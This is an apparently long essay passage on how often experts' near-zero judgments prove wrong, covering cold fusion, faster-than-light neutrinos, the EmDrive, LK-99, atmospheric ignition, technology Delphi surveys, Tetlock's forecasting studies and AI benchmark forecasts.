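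The Energy Research Advisory Board's *Cold Fusion Research* (1989), a review for the US Department of Energy, gave several reasons for doubt. When two deuterium nuclei fuse by any known reaction, they leave behind helium or tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. Generating one watt of heat this way would produce about a trillion such atoms every second. Nobody found anything close to that, and the neutrons that Pons and Fleischmann reported were a billion times too few. Fusion in palladium was also unlikely in theory. According to Greco's *Review of 1989 and 2004 DOE Reports* (2021), deuterium nuclei are more than twice as far apart in palladium as in an ordinary molecule, where they are 0.074 nanometres apart and fusion is already so rare that a cloud with the mass of the Sun would produce one event a year.

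Greco counts 18 heat experiments from the 1989 review, 13 of which found no excess heat. The Energy Research Advisory Board's panel still declined to say that anyone had disproved every claim. Even supporters admitted that the effect came and went for unknown reasons, so they could attribute any negative result to a failed experiment. The panel opposed a special research programme but was sympathetic to modest funding for careful experiments.

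That was a sensible way to act on a near-zero judgment, and later work has supported it. In a second government review in 2004, most reviewers found the evidence inconclusive and one was convinced. A Google-funded collaboration then tried again in case the field had given up too early, and *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion* (2019) reports no evidence of the effect. Nuclear News' *ARPA-E picks eight teams to prove—or debunk—low-energy nuclear reactions* (2023) describes another $10 million of American funding meant to settle the matter. In 2025 a Canadian group showed that electrochemistry can raise the rate of fusion in palladium, but only by 15%, and they started the fusion by firing deuterium ions at the metal. According to Physics World's *Electrochemical loading boosts deuterium fusion in a palladium target* (2025), the apparatus yields less than one ten-billionth of the energy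 it uses.

### Neutrinos, the EmDrive and LK-99

In September 2011 physicists on the OPERA experiment reported that neutrinos, particles that pass through rock almost undisturbed, had travelled 730 km from CERN to a laboratory in Italy faster than light. World Nuclear News' *Faster-than-light neutrinos puzzle scientists* puts the excess speed at 20 parts per million, which would shorten the trip by tens of nanoseconds. The team had looked for a mistake, found none and asked others to help. The physicist Jim Al-Khalili offered to eat his boxer shorts on live television if the result held up.

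He had observational evidence as well as Einstein's theory. In 1987, neutrinos from an exploding star about 160,000 light years away arrived a few hours before its light, which took longer to escape from the star. If they had travelled 20 parts per million faster than light, they would have arrived more than three years before the light. This was strong evidence that neutrinos don't travel that fast, but it wasn't conclusive because those neutrinos carried far less energy than CERN's.

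In February 2012 CERN announced two possible timing faults. Correcting one would have enlarged the anomaly, and correcting the other would have reduced it (Physics Today, *CERN issues statement about OPERA neutrino result*, 2012). By June four experiments in the Italian laboratory, including OPERA, had measured neutrino speeds consistent with that of light, and CERN attributed the original result to a faulty part of OPERA's fibre-optic timing system. The revised version of *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector in the CNGS* (2011) reports the same conclusion from 15,223 neutrino events. The first claim had also rested on more than 15,000 events, but collecting more could not have exposed the fault, because the same cable affected the timing of them all.

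The EmDrive, which the British engineer Roger Shawyer proposed around 2001, is a closed metal cone filled with microwaves. Shawyer claimed that the waves push harder on the wide end than on the narrow one, so the cone moves without expelling anything. Physicists objected that this leaves out the push on the sloping sides, which cancels the difference, and that a net force would violate conservation of momentum. In 2016 a NASA team nevertheless reported a thrust of 1.2 millinewtons per kilowatt, about 360 times the thrust from a light beam of the same power.

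A thrust like that would also make the EmDrive a perpetual motion machine. The power a force delivers to a moving object is the force times the speed. At 1.2 millinewtons per kilowatt, an EmDrive moving faster than about 830 km per second would gain energy faster than its power supply provided it. Martin Tajmar's group in Dresden traced the apparent thrust to ordinary causes, mainly heat that shifted the balance of the apparatus. The thrust disappeared when they changed the mounting.

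LK-99 is a compound of lead, copper, phosphorus and oxygen. In July 2023 a South Korean team announced that it was a superconductor, a material that carries current without resistance, at temperatures above the boiling point of water. No law of physics rules out such a material, but all known superconductors need cold or enormous pressure. Many specialists doubted the claim, but they did not unanimously give it a near-zero probability, and for a few days traders on prediction markets gave it a fair chance. Within about a month other laboratories had explained the evidence. An impurity, copper sulphide, caused the sudden drop in resistance, and the samples that seemed to half-float were weakly magnetic. Pure crystals of LK-99 were insulators. These findings settled the question for LK-99 but are very weak evidence about whether another material might work.

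### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

At a 1942 meeting in Berkeley, Edward Teller asked whether an atomic bomb might set off a fusion reaction that spread through the air. Robert Oppenheimer was worried enough to take a train to Michigan to see Arthur Compton, a senior leader of the bomb project. Hans Bethe did the first calculation. In the interview that Horgan published as *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe recalled finding the reaction "incredibly unlikely".

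Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the fuller argument in LA-602, a secret Los Alamos report of August 1946, a year after the first test. A reaction can spread only if it produces energy faster than the hot air loses it. When two nitrogen nuclei fuse, they release up to 17.7 million electronvolts. The fragments pass some of this energy to electrons, which radiate it as X-rays, and the air is transparent enough for the X-rays to escape. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists deliberately assumed a rate that was almost certainly too high. Even at that rate, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature.

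By the report's own figures, the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains at a little over 100 billion degrees. But Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, put the temperature of the air in a nuclear explosion at a few million degrees. They also describe how physicists at Oak Ridge built an accelerator in the 1950s to measure the fusion rates and found that nitrogen fuses less readily than was assumed in LA-602.

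People disagree about how certain the answer was in July 1945. Bethe said it was completely clear before the test. Wiescher and Langanke say that without measured reaction rates nobody could call ignition impossible. Teller wrote in October 1945 that the risk had been greater for the first bomb than it would be for a hydrogen bomb, because the earlier conclusions had required longer extrapolations from known facts. LA-602 ended by recommending further work because its argument was complex and had little experimental support. In 1979 two physicists at the Livermore laboratory calculated that igniting even an ocean with twenty times its actual share of deuterium would take a bomb of about 20 million megatons, some 400,000 times the largest ever exploded.

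The probability most often attached to this episode, three in a million, comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, based on a conversation with Compton. LA-602 gives no probability. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the passage from Buck. In her account, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth were "more than approximately three in one million", and calculation gave a figure slightly below that. So the number began as a limit on acceptable risk. In 1975 the radiation physicist Horace Dudley quoted it in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists as if it were an estimate, and Horgan's addendum gives it as one in three million, which is one-ninth of Buck's figure.

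Compton may never have given the figure. Bethe thought Buck had completely misunderstood Compton, and replied to Dudley that "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* points out that many of Compton's remarks in Buck's article repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word, and doubts how much of the interview took place.

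Our confidence that a nuclear explosion could not ignite the atmosphere comes from physics, because tests could never have verified a probability as low as three in a million. Governments have exploded about 500 nuclear weapons in the atmosphere without igniting it, which by the rule of three is consistent with a chance as high as 0.6% per test. Supporting three in a million would take a million tests without ignition, and if one had ignited the atmosphere, nobody would have survived to record it.

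### What separates these cases from flight and chain reactions

Three features might explain why these dismissals held: a law of physics that rules out the technology, a claimed effect that others could test immediately, and many independent failed attempts. The table compares these dismissals with those of flight and atomic energy.

| Dismissal | General law against it | Effect measurable at once | Independent failures |
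|---|---|---|---|
| Perpetual motion, 1775 | Yes, though not yet fully established | Yes, if someone brings a machine | Many |
| Cold fusion, 1989 | No | Yes | Many within months |
| Faster neutrinos, 2011 | Yes, relativity | Yes | Several |
| EmDrive | Yes, momentum | Yes | A few |
| LK-99, 2023 | No | Yes | Many within weeks |
| Atmospheric ignition | No, a calculation | No | None that could settle it |
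| Flight, 1901 | No | No | Many over centuries |
| Atomic energy, 1933–36 | No | No | Some |

A physical law is the best single ground for a near-zero judgment. None of the dismissals that later proved wrong had one, although Newcomb treated his scaling argument as a law. But the law has to cover the actual claim. In 1903 Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde showed that radium gives off enough heat to melt its own weight of ice in about an hour, and keeps doing so. An academician in 1775 would probably have dismissed a stone that stayed warm for centuries as perpetual motion. Conservation of energy rules out only energy from nothing, so it allows for heat from a source that nobody has discovered.

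The case against cold fusion shows that a dismissal can also hold without a physical law behind it. Fusing deuterium does release energy, and the Energy Research Advisory Board's theoretical objection was that cold fusion would need "an entirely new nuclear process". Physicists could have said the same about useful atomic energy in 1936, two years before Hahn and Strassmann found such a process. On theory alone, the critics of cold fusion were in much the same position as Bohr. But in 1989 they had to judge only the method that Pons and Fleischmann had described and said they had already made work, while Bohr was judging everything that anyone might discover later.

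Scientists can settle whether an effect is real more quickly when they can measure it, whichever way the answer goes. Oppenheimer gave up his proof that fission was impossible within a few hours because Alvarez could show him the pulses. When an effect can't be repeated on demand, scientists may stay wrong for much longer. In 1772, three years before its vote on perpetual motion, members of the same Paris Academy, including Antoine Lavoisier, examined a stone that villagers said had fallen from the sky and concluded that it had not. French scientists mostly changed their minds after 1803, when thousands of stones fell near L'Aigle and the physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot investigated.

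A long run of failures is evidence against a technology only to the extent that the failures tested the claim in question. Attempts at flight had been failing for centuries by 1901, as Newcomb pointed out, but people who jumped off towers with feathered wings were not testing a glider with a petrol engine. The failures to reproduce cold fusion in 1989 were stronger evidence because the laboratories were competent and were attempting what Pons and Fleischmann described.

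Atmospheric ignition is an exception to this pattern. There was no effect to measure and no general law against it, and the judgment rested on a calculation, as Newcomb's had. But Newcomb and Rutherford had calculated what particular methods could do, whereas LA-602 overstated the danger wherever the facts were uncertain, so its conclusion did not depend on knowing the true reaction rate. A dismissal of flight also has to hold against every inventor looking for a way around it, while nobody was trying to make the atmosphere burn. The lack of a known route is therefore a better argument against an accident than against an invention, though the physicists could still have missed a route.

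### Clarke's law

Arthur C. Clarke's first law is that a distinguished but elderly scientist is almost certainly right when he says that something is possible, and very probably wrong when he says that it is impossible.

The overtaken dismissals seem to give only partial support to the second half of Clarke's first law, which holds that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something impossible is very probably wrong. Kelvin was 72, Newcomb 66 and Rutherford 62, but Wilbur Wright was 34 when he said flight was fifty years away, and Oppenheimer was 34 when he "disproved" fission. Older scientists also made dismissals that held. John Huizenga and Norman Ramsey, the co-chairs of the 1989 cold fusion panel, were 68 and 74, and Ramsey had won a Nobel Prize a month before the panel reported. Bethe was 69 when he told Dudley that ignition was simply impossible. The first half of the law,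 that such a scientist is almost certainly right when he calls something possible, fails for Fleischmann, who was a 61-year-old Fellow of the Royal Society when he announced that he had achieved cold fusion. These cases are too few and too hand-picked to settle whether age makes a difference.

Clarke offers a more useful explanation of the errors, dividing them into two kinds. In a "failure of nerve", forecasters have all the facts they need but reject the conclusion, as Newcomb did. In a "failure of imagination", forecasters don't allow for a decisive fact that has yet to be discovered, as with Comte on the stars or Bohr on atomic energy.

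A failure of imagination is much harder to check for in advance than the other kind of failure. In 1989 any supporter of cold fusion could have accused the panel of one, and believers in the EmDrive could accuse its critics of one today. The accusation fits every dismissal equally well until the search for the missing fact succeeds or fails.

### Why lists of famous errors give no error rate

Books of failed predictions leave out correct dismissals, which are hard to add back because they usually leave little trace. For example, a professor may read a letter about a magnetic motor and throw it away, and nobody writes about it. The Paris Academy of Sciences left a thinner record after 1775, when it voted to reject perpetual motion papers without examining them.

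Suppose a book lists ten famous errors, and there were no others. The invented figures below show what the error rate would be for different numbers of forgotten correct dismissals.

| Famous errors | Forgotten correct dismissals | All dismissals | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 50% |
| 10 | 90 | 100 | 10% |
| 10 | 990 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 | 0.1% |

The book would be identical in every row. A reader who concludes from it that experts are usually wrong has assumed something like the top row, while a reader who gives it little weight has assumed something like the bottom one.

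Some wrong dismissals also go unrecorded. If only one in ten becomes famous, the ten in the book represent 100, and the error rate in the bottom row rises from 0.1% to about 1%. Adding well-known correct dismissals does not solve the problem. Cold fusion and LK-99 are remembered because the claims made headlines, and they may not resemble the thousands of proposals that experts reject without publicity.

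The Academy's archive is a better source, because Jacob could examine both the rejected and the celebrated papers. It contains more than 300 attempts to square the circle, all of which failed. These were not independent trials, since Lindemann's proof means that they were all bound to fail for the same reason, so the rule of three can't be used to put the chance of wrongly rejecting such a paper below 1%.

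## How often events called impossible happened in large sets of forecasts

Several groups have surveyed experts about dozens or hundreds of future technologies, and reviewers have later checked which ones arrived. These sets avoid the selection effect that distorts collections of famous errors. However, their compilers mostly listed things they thought would happen, so the sets contain few near-zero judgments. The best-known count of such judgments comes from politics, where the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that about 15% of events that experts gave little or no chance happened.

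### RAND's 1964 survey

*Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) describes an early survey by RAND, an American research organisation that worked closely with the military. In it, 82 people on six panels answered questionnaires about science, population, automation, space, war and weapons. Just over half of them worked for RAND or advised it. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again. Each panel returned about 15 questionnaires in each of the four rounds.

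The survey's experts could answer "never" without thinking a development was nearly impossible. For each development, Gordon and Helmer asked for the year by which an expert thought there was an even chance that it would have happened. They then plotted the median year and the middle half of the answers on a time scale that ended in "never". An expert who gave a development a 40% chance of ever happening could not name such a year, so "never" was the only answer that fitted. An expert who put the chance near zero would have given the same answer.

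Two of the developments with a median answer of "never" were a military force on the Moon and a "heliocentric strategic fleet", meaning armed spacecraft in orbit around the Sun. Neither exists, but a quarter of the answers predicted the military force on the Moon by 1999, so the panel as a whole did not think it impossible. Two correct dismissals out of two are also very weak evidence, since they are consistent with a failure rate as high as 78%.

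Some panelists answered "never" for developments that the rest of their panel expected. On the science panel, the median date for a direct brain-computer link that would extend human intelligence was 2020, but at least a quarter of the answers were "never". People with brain implants can now control a computer, but a reviewer would have to decide whether that extends their intelligence before judging those experts right or wrong.

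The weapons panel left a more promising record. Its members suggested 58 weapon systems and dropped 26 because most of the panel thought them unlikely to be feasible, ineffective, or both. Someone could check those 26 today, but would first have to work out which ones the panel had considered infeasible. Gordon and Helmer also admitted rejecting some ideas early without pressing supporters for their reasons.

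Most of the obvious errors in the survey came from expecting too much. The combined forecasts were for a permanent base on the Moon by 1984 and people on Mars by 2000. In a short retrospective for RAND, *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, Bauman (2020) notes that the panels did better on oral contraceptives, artificial organs and automatic translation. Bauman gives selected examples but does not count hits and misses or check whether the "never" answers were right.

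Agreement among experts can't replace a count of how often events they called impossible happened. Between the first and last time that Gordon and Helmer asked a question, the range covering the middle half of the answers typically shrank to five-eighths of its original width. The experts had seen one another's answers and some of the reasons for them, but they could not observe the future any better than before.

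### Japan's national surveys

The Japanese government has run Delphi surveys about every five years since 1970, asking experts about developments up to 30 years ahead. Reviewers later classify each topic as realised, partly realised or not realised. The Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) gives the results for the first five surveys, each assessed roughly 20 years later.

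| Survey | Realised | Partly realised | Not realised | Realised at least partly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (1970) | 28% | 36% | 36% | 64% |
| Second | 21% | 63% | 16% | 84% |
| Third | 20% | 51% | 29% | 71% |
| Fourth | 16% | 55% | 29% | 71% |
| Fifth (1991) | 10% | 58% | 32% | 68% |

The usual summary is that about 70% of the topics came true, but this depends heavily on whether partly realised topics count. In the second survey, 84% of topics came true if they count and 21% if they don't. The trend also depends on this choice, because the share of fully realised topics fell from 28% to 10% between the first and fifth surveys, while the share that were at least partly realised rose slightly. These rates also count a topic as realised if it had arrived by the time of the review, even if the experts had expected it much sooner.

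A later review, described in the Institute for Future Engineering's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023), covered topics from the fifth to seventh surveys, all from the 1990s. Reviewers first judged each topic, then looked for public evidence that the supposedly realised ones existed. They sent experts questionnaires about topics they could not assess objectively, and settled the final ratings at meetings. This is a sensible way to deal with vague topics, though it still relies on opinion in the hardest cases.

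The published realisation rates combine all topics, with no separate rate for any that experts expected never to arrive. About 30% of the proposed developments had not arrived, but that figure does not show how many dismissed developments did. The organisers chose topics that seemed worth asking about, so they probably left out ideas that everyone considered hopeless.

### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

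In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 technical innovations that they called "very likely" by the end of the century. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reports ratings by eight people with scientific and industrial backgrounds of how each forecast had turned out. According to *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016), a rating of 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 a good one that had come true, 3 "not yet", and 4 or 5 a failure. A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower.

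About 45 of the 100 forecasts passed. The rule was fairly strict, because a forecast with seven ratings of 2 and one of 3 would average 2.125 and fail. The judges also disagreed a good deal about how many innovations had occurred, especially where Kahn and Wiener had been vague. Even so, accuracy varied widely between fields. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were accurate, including the forecast of widespread computer use in business. Two forecasts of human hibernation were among the worst.

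Kahn and Wiener also listed 25 "less likely" possibilities, but gave none of them a near-zero probability. They described these as even-money bets "give or take a factor of five", which Muehlhauser calculates as odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between about 17% and 83%. Albright's panel did not rate these 25, only the list of 100.

The list of 100 "very likely" innovations implies a low probability that each would fail to arrive. If the "less likely" group went up to 83%, each "very likely" innovation should have had a higher chance than that, and so less than a 17% chance of failing to arrive by 2000. About 55% of them failed. Muehlhauser calls this extreme overconfidence, worse than ordinary people typically show in laboratory tests of general knowledge. What Kahn and Wiener meant is somewhat unclear, since they also said that their book did not try to predict any particular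 aspect of the future. Even if "very likely" meant only 65–90%, they were still overconfident.

This result suggests that technology forecasters can be badly wrong when they feel sure, but their error was the opposite of Newcomb's. They underestimated the chance that something would go wrong with an expected invention. This does not imply that they would also underestimate the chance of an unexpected one.

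Later researchers compared larger collections of forecasts to learn why some were more accurate than others. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) traces this work to a 2012 report that Carie Mullins of the Tauri Group, a consultancy, prepared for the US Defense Department. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), which Mullins co-wrote, tested nine features of forecasts. Only the method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones.

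These findings give some reason to distrust an expert who says "never" on instinct, because that is a qualitative forecast with the longest possible horizon. But none of the published results from RAND, Japan, Albright, or Mullins and Fye's group show how often a technology arrived after experts had judged that it never would.

### Tetlock's experts and the 15% figure

In a study that ran from 1984 to 2004, Tetlock analysed 82,361 political and economic predictions by 284 experts. About 15% of the events they gave little or no chance happened, and about 27% of the "sure things" did not. Tetlock published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The figures here come from the physicist Leonard Mlodinow's summary of that book in his New York Times review of Tetlock and Gardner's *Superforecasting* (2015).

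The meaning of the 15% depends on how Tetlock asked the questions. Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment*, a summary of the book, that experts usually saw three possible outcomes and gave each a mark from 0 to 10, with the marks adding up to 10, so a mark of 3 meant a 30% chance. Typical outcomes might be economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%.

Because the marks went up in steps of 10 percentage points, an expert could not state a probability of 1%. Someone who thought the three outcomes had chances of 96%, 3% and 1% would have had to write 10, 0 and 0, as would someone who thought the chances were 99.8%, 0.1% and 0.1%. If experts rounded to the nearest mark, a zero could stand for anything below 5%, and up to 5% of the outcomes they marked zero could have happened even if they were perfectly calibrated.

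The observed 15% is three times that limit, so the experts seem to have been overconfident. The excess would be smaller if "little or no chance" also covered some marks of 1, which stand for 10%. But we can learn very little from this figure about an expert who really meant 1% or 0.1%. Suppose experts gave 1,000 zeros, half meaning 4% and half meaning 0.1%, and 150 of the events happened. Here are two ways this could have happened.

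| What the expert meant | Events in the first case | Events in the second case |
|---|---|---|
| 4% (500 forecasts) | 140 (28%) | 75 (15%) |
| 0.1% (500 forecasts) | 10 (2%) | 75 (15%) |
| All zeros (1,000 forecasts) | 150 (15%) | 150 (15%) |

Tetlock's data would be the same in both cases. The 0.1% judgments were 20 times too low in the first case and 150 times too low in the second, where the experts who meant 0.1% knew no more than those who meant 4%.

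The three-way format also means that the 15% and the 27% must overlap. When an expert gives one outcome 10 marks, the other two get zero, and if the "sure thing" fails, one of those two has to happen. So if 27 out of 100 sure things fail, 27 of the 200 matching zeros happen, which is 13.5%. Much of the 15% may therefore come from experts who were too sure of one outcome and had not thought separately about the other two. That is quite different from studying a proposed machine and concluding that it cannot work.

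The outcomes were also fairly ordinary, since economies often grow by more than 3.25% and governments often lose elections. With three outcomes, each has an average chance of 33% before anyone knows anything about the country. An expert who gives one of them zero is claiming to know a lot, but Collins reports that the experts barely did better than someone who gave every outcome an equal chance. A technology that most people consider impossible usually starts from a much lower base rate.

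The 82,361 predictions average about 290 per expert, and many experts forecast the same events. The predictions are therefore not independent, so the 15% figure is less certain than it would be if they were.

Expertise helped only a little. The experts did better than Berkeley undergraduates, but according to Collins they were no more accurate in their own field than outside it. Thinking style made more difference: Tetlock's "foxes", who drew on many ideas, were better calibrated than his "hedgehogs", who applied one big idea everywhere. When something surprised them, foxes changed their minds about 59% as much as their earlier answers implied they should, and hedgehogs 19% as much. Many experts also remembered giving higher probabilities to the events that happened than they had, which is a good reason to rely on written forecasts.

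Tetlock and Gardner say that the common summary of these results, that experts did no better than a chimpanzee throwing darts, goes too far. The average expert did little better than guessing on many questions, but beat chance most easily when forecasting one year ahead. Accuracy fell close to chance only for forecasts three to five years ahead. Most near-zero judgments about technology look further ahead than five years.

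### Borders and nuclear weapons

Tetlock also asked some experts for much longer forecasts, and by 2022 he could score them. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, reports on forecasts from 13 experts in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups judged whether particular countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged whether particular borders would change or regions would break away. Each expert gave a single probability for each event, which avoids the problem with three-way questions.

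These events were rarer than those in the main study. Over 25 years, the answer was yes for 5 of the 42 nuclear questions (12%) and 9 of the 40 border questions (23%). The five nuclear cases involved only three countries, because Pakistan and North Korea each appeared in both years' questions and India appeared in one.

The scale was still coarse, with nothing between 0 and 10%. When some participants complained about this, the researchers told them to round down to zero if they thought the chance was closer to zero ("virtually impossible") than to 10%. As a result, 65% of all the judgments were zeros. Tetlock and colleagues now say they should have used a continuous scale.

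When most answers are "no", forecasters can look accurate without knowing much. The study reports how often forecasts fell on the right side of 50%, and its table leaves out forecasts of exactly 50%. Readers can use the same counts to calculate how often someone would have been right by always answering "no".

| Forecasters | Right side of 50% | Saying "no" every time | Events given more than 50% | Events among forecasts below 50% |
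|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, experts | 96.2% | 92.0% | 51 of 69 | 18 of 792 |
| Nuclear, others | 94.3% | 93.8% | 46 of 111 | 65 of 1,711 |
| Borders, experts | 90.0% | 86.7% | 56 of 152 | 96 of 1,066 |
| Borders, others | 89.3% | 86.4% | 110 of 324 | 214 of 2,238 |

The non-experts scored 94.3% on nuclear weapons, only slightly above the 93.8% they would have scored by answering "no" every time. The experts were much better at picking out the countries that did go nuclear. They gave 74% of those events a chance above 50%, compared with 41% for the non-experts. On borders the two groups differed little, with 37% for experts and 34% for non-experts.

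Low base rates make Brier scores look better in the same way. A person who gave every 25-year nuclear question a probability of zero would have scored 0.12, much better than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. Forecasting the true base rate for every question would have scored slightly better, at 0.105, though nobody could have known that rate in advance. Averaged over the three horizons, the nuclear experts scored 0.034 and the others 0.057, while a forecast of the base rate would have scored about 0.08. On border questions, the experts scored 0.097, slightly worse than the others at 0.092.

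The table also puts an upper limit on how often the zeros were wrong. Events happened after 393 forecasts below 50%, so even if all of those forecasts had been zeros, only about 10% of the roughly 4,000 zeros would have failed. The true rate is lower if any of those forecasts were 10–40%, and it could be below 5%, in which case the zeros would be well calibrated. So the study does not confirm the 15% from the earlier work, and can't show whether the forecasters were right to treat these events as virtually impossible.

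The rate also depends on which countries the researchers asked about. They left out places like Iceland and Fiji, where a nuclear programme was hardly conceivable, because they wanted questions of middling difficulty. If they had added 300 questions about such countries and nothing had happened there, the base rate would have fallen from 12% to about 1.5%. Almost everyone would have answered the new questions with a zero, so the failure rate for zeros would have fallen too, without anyone becoming a better forecaster. The 15% in Tetlock's main study also depends on which questions were included, and the failure rate for any list of dismissed technologies would depend on which technologies were listed.

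On average, forecasters overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons, and non-experts did so more than experts. They underestimated border changes, but the gap was statistically clear only for the five-year forecasts. Raising all small probabilities on the assumption that experts set them too low would therefore have made the nuclear forecasts worse.

Small probabilities also add up over long periods. A 4% chance in each five-year period rounds down to zero on Tetlock's scale, but over 25 years it comes to about 18%. Most people whose five-year forecast was 10% or more raised it for longer periods by less than a constant risk would imply. Nuclear experts came closest to the implied increase. A forecast that a technology has "almost no chance" is therefore unclear unless it gives a period.

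In 1997 the researchers also asked about the use of a nuclear weapon in combat, which had not happened since 1945. The nuclear experts gave it an average chance of 11% within 25 years, and the others gave 18%. It did not happen, so the experts scored better. But 25 years without a nuclear attack are consistent with a chance as high as 11% per year, and if an attack had occurred, the experts would have scored worse than the others. For an event this rare, the ranking of forecasters depends on a single outcome, and Tetlock and colleagues warn that one nuclear war could have removed the best forecasters from the top of the ranking.

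### From politics to technology

Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the nuclear experts did well because building a bomb depends on engineering principles that scientists understand much better than the causes of border changes. If so, experts might also do better on technology than on politics, at least when the science is mature. The hypothesis is reasonable, but the study covered only two topics, and its forecasters spent about a minute on each country.

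Those nuclear forecasts also differ from the dismissals of Newcomb and Rutherford because by 1988 everyone knew that a nuclear bomb could work. The experts were judging which governments would decide to build one and manage to do so. An expert in 1997 could look for reactors and weapons programmes, signs that had no equivalent in 1933, when nobody knew to look for fission. The results may therefore carry over fairly well to similar forecasts, such as whether a company will bring a proven technology to market. They are much weaker evidence about whether someone will discover a way to do what nobody has done before.

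The 15% rate itself applies even less well to technology forecasts. Tetlock's experts were choosing between ordinary outcomes, one of which had to happen, while most proposed inventions may never work at all. A technology expert's "no chance" could therefore be wrong much less than 15% of the time, or more often if the forecasts covered only contested projects with serious researchers behind them. Tetlock's result is still a reason to be suspicious of such judgments, since well-qualified people gave the lowest probability on the scale to events that happened far more often than they expected.

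That suspicion is reason enough not to accept an unsupported "no chance" as proof that the probability is below 1%, but we can't derive a corrected figure from it. Testing whether a forecaster can tell 1% from 0.1% requires a scale that includes both. In a 2022 tournament on catastrophic risks, participants could state probabilities that small, including for developments in AI.

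## Near-zero forecasts about AI and algorithms that have come due

People have made near-zero judgments about computers since the 1950s, and we can now check some of them. One of the earliest with a detailed argument was about machine translation.

### Bar-Hillel's case against machine translation

In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel (1960) based his argument on a four-sentence story. A boy called John looks for his toy box and finds it. "The box was in the pen," the story continues, and John is happy. "Pen" can mean a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play, and a translator has to know which is meant if the other language has different words for them. Human readers choose the playpen at once because they know roughly how big toy boxes, writing pens and playpens are. Bar-Hillel claimed that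 "no existing or imaginable program" would let a computer do the same.

His colleagues usually asked why nobody could give the machine this knowledge. Bar-Hillel replied that it would need a "universal encyclopedia", which he called "utterly chimerical" because people know an endless number of facts. Someone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on, and infers these facts when needed. Bar-Hillel accepted that a machine might make such inferences too, but said that nobody had seriously proposed a way to do it. He also rejected the mathematician Warren Weaver's suggestion that a machine could settle a word's meaning by looking at enough of the surrounding words, because he thought this worked only for an intelligent reader.

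Language models now routinely resolve sentences like this. The journalist Robert Wright (2026) explains that they develop their own way of representing meaning while learning to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, without anyone giving them a dictionary or building in the link between words and meanings. Bar-Hillel was right that translation requires knowledge of the world, and he even considered supplying it, but he wrongly assumed that people would have to write it down. Like Bohr on atomic energy, he did not foresee a method that nobody had yet found.

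How wrong Bar-Hillel was depends on which of his sentences we score. He twice limited his claim about high-quality translation to "the foreseeable future", which is fair if that means twenty or thirty years, but he also used the word "imaginable", which has no such limit. Two years later, Bar-Hillel (1962) wrote that unaided machine translation "will never approach that of qualified human translators", even for scientific texts. His practical advice has aged better. He favoured a "brain-machine partnership" from the beginning (Asia Times, 2020), and for decades the best way to use machine translation was to have a person correct its output.

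### The 2022 tournament

Bar-Hillel gave no probability, so his forecast has no Brier or log score. Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament did give probabilities. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers rewarded the 80 superforecasters and 89 experts who took part for accurate forecasts and for arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The tournament ran in four stages from June to October 2022, ending a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It is best known for its estimates of the chance of human extinction, but many of its questions were about ordinary developments over the next few years.

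By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts. Four of the results concerned AI benchmarks, where progress was faster than most participants expected. Three of the benchmarks were MATH, a set of competition problems; MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects; and QuALITY, a test of understanding long passages. The fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary-school students. AI systems achieved this in July 2025.

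The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened and its penalty under the log score, treating each group's figure as a single forecast.

| Result | Superforecasters | Log penalty | Experts | Log penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 2.38 | 21.4% | 1.54 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 2.63 | 25% | 1.39 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 1.60 | 43.5% | 0.83 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 3.77 | 8.6% | 2.45 |
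| Average | 9.7% | 2.60 | 24.6% | 1.55 |

Answering 50% each time would have given a log penalty of 0.69, so both groups did badly on these questions. The difference between them looks much smaller under the Brier score. On the olympiad question, the superforecasters scored 0.95 and the experts 0.84. A forecast of 0.1% would have scored just under 1, only slightly worse than the superforecasters' score, but its log penalty would have been 6.91.

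Only the superforecasters' 2.3% counts as a near-zero judgment. They had been asked when AI would win gold, and they thought it would very probably take longer than it did. Events that well-calibrated forecasters put at 2.3% still happen about one time in 43, so this result alone can't show that the superforecasters were overconfident.

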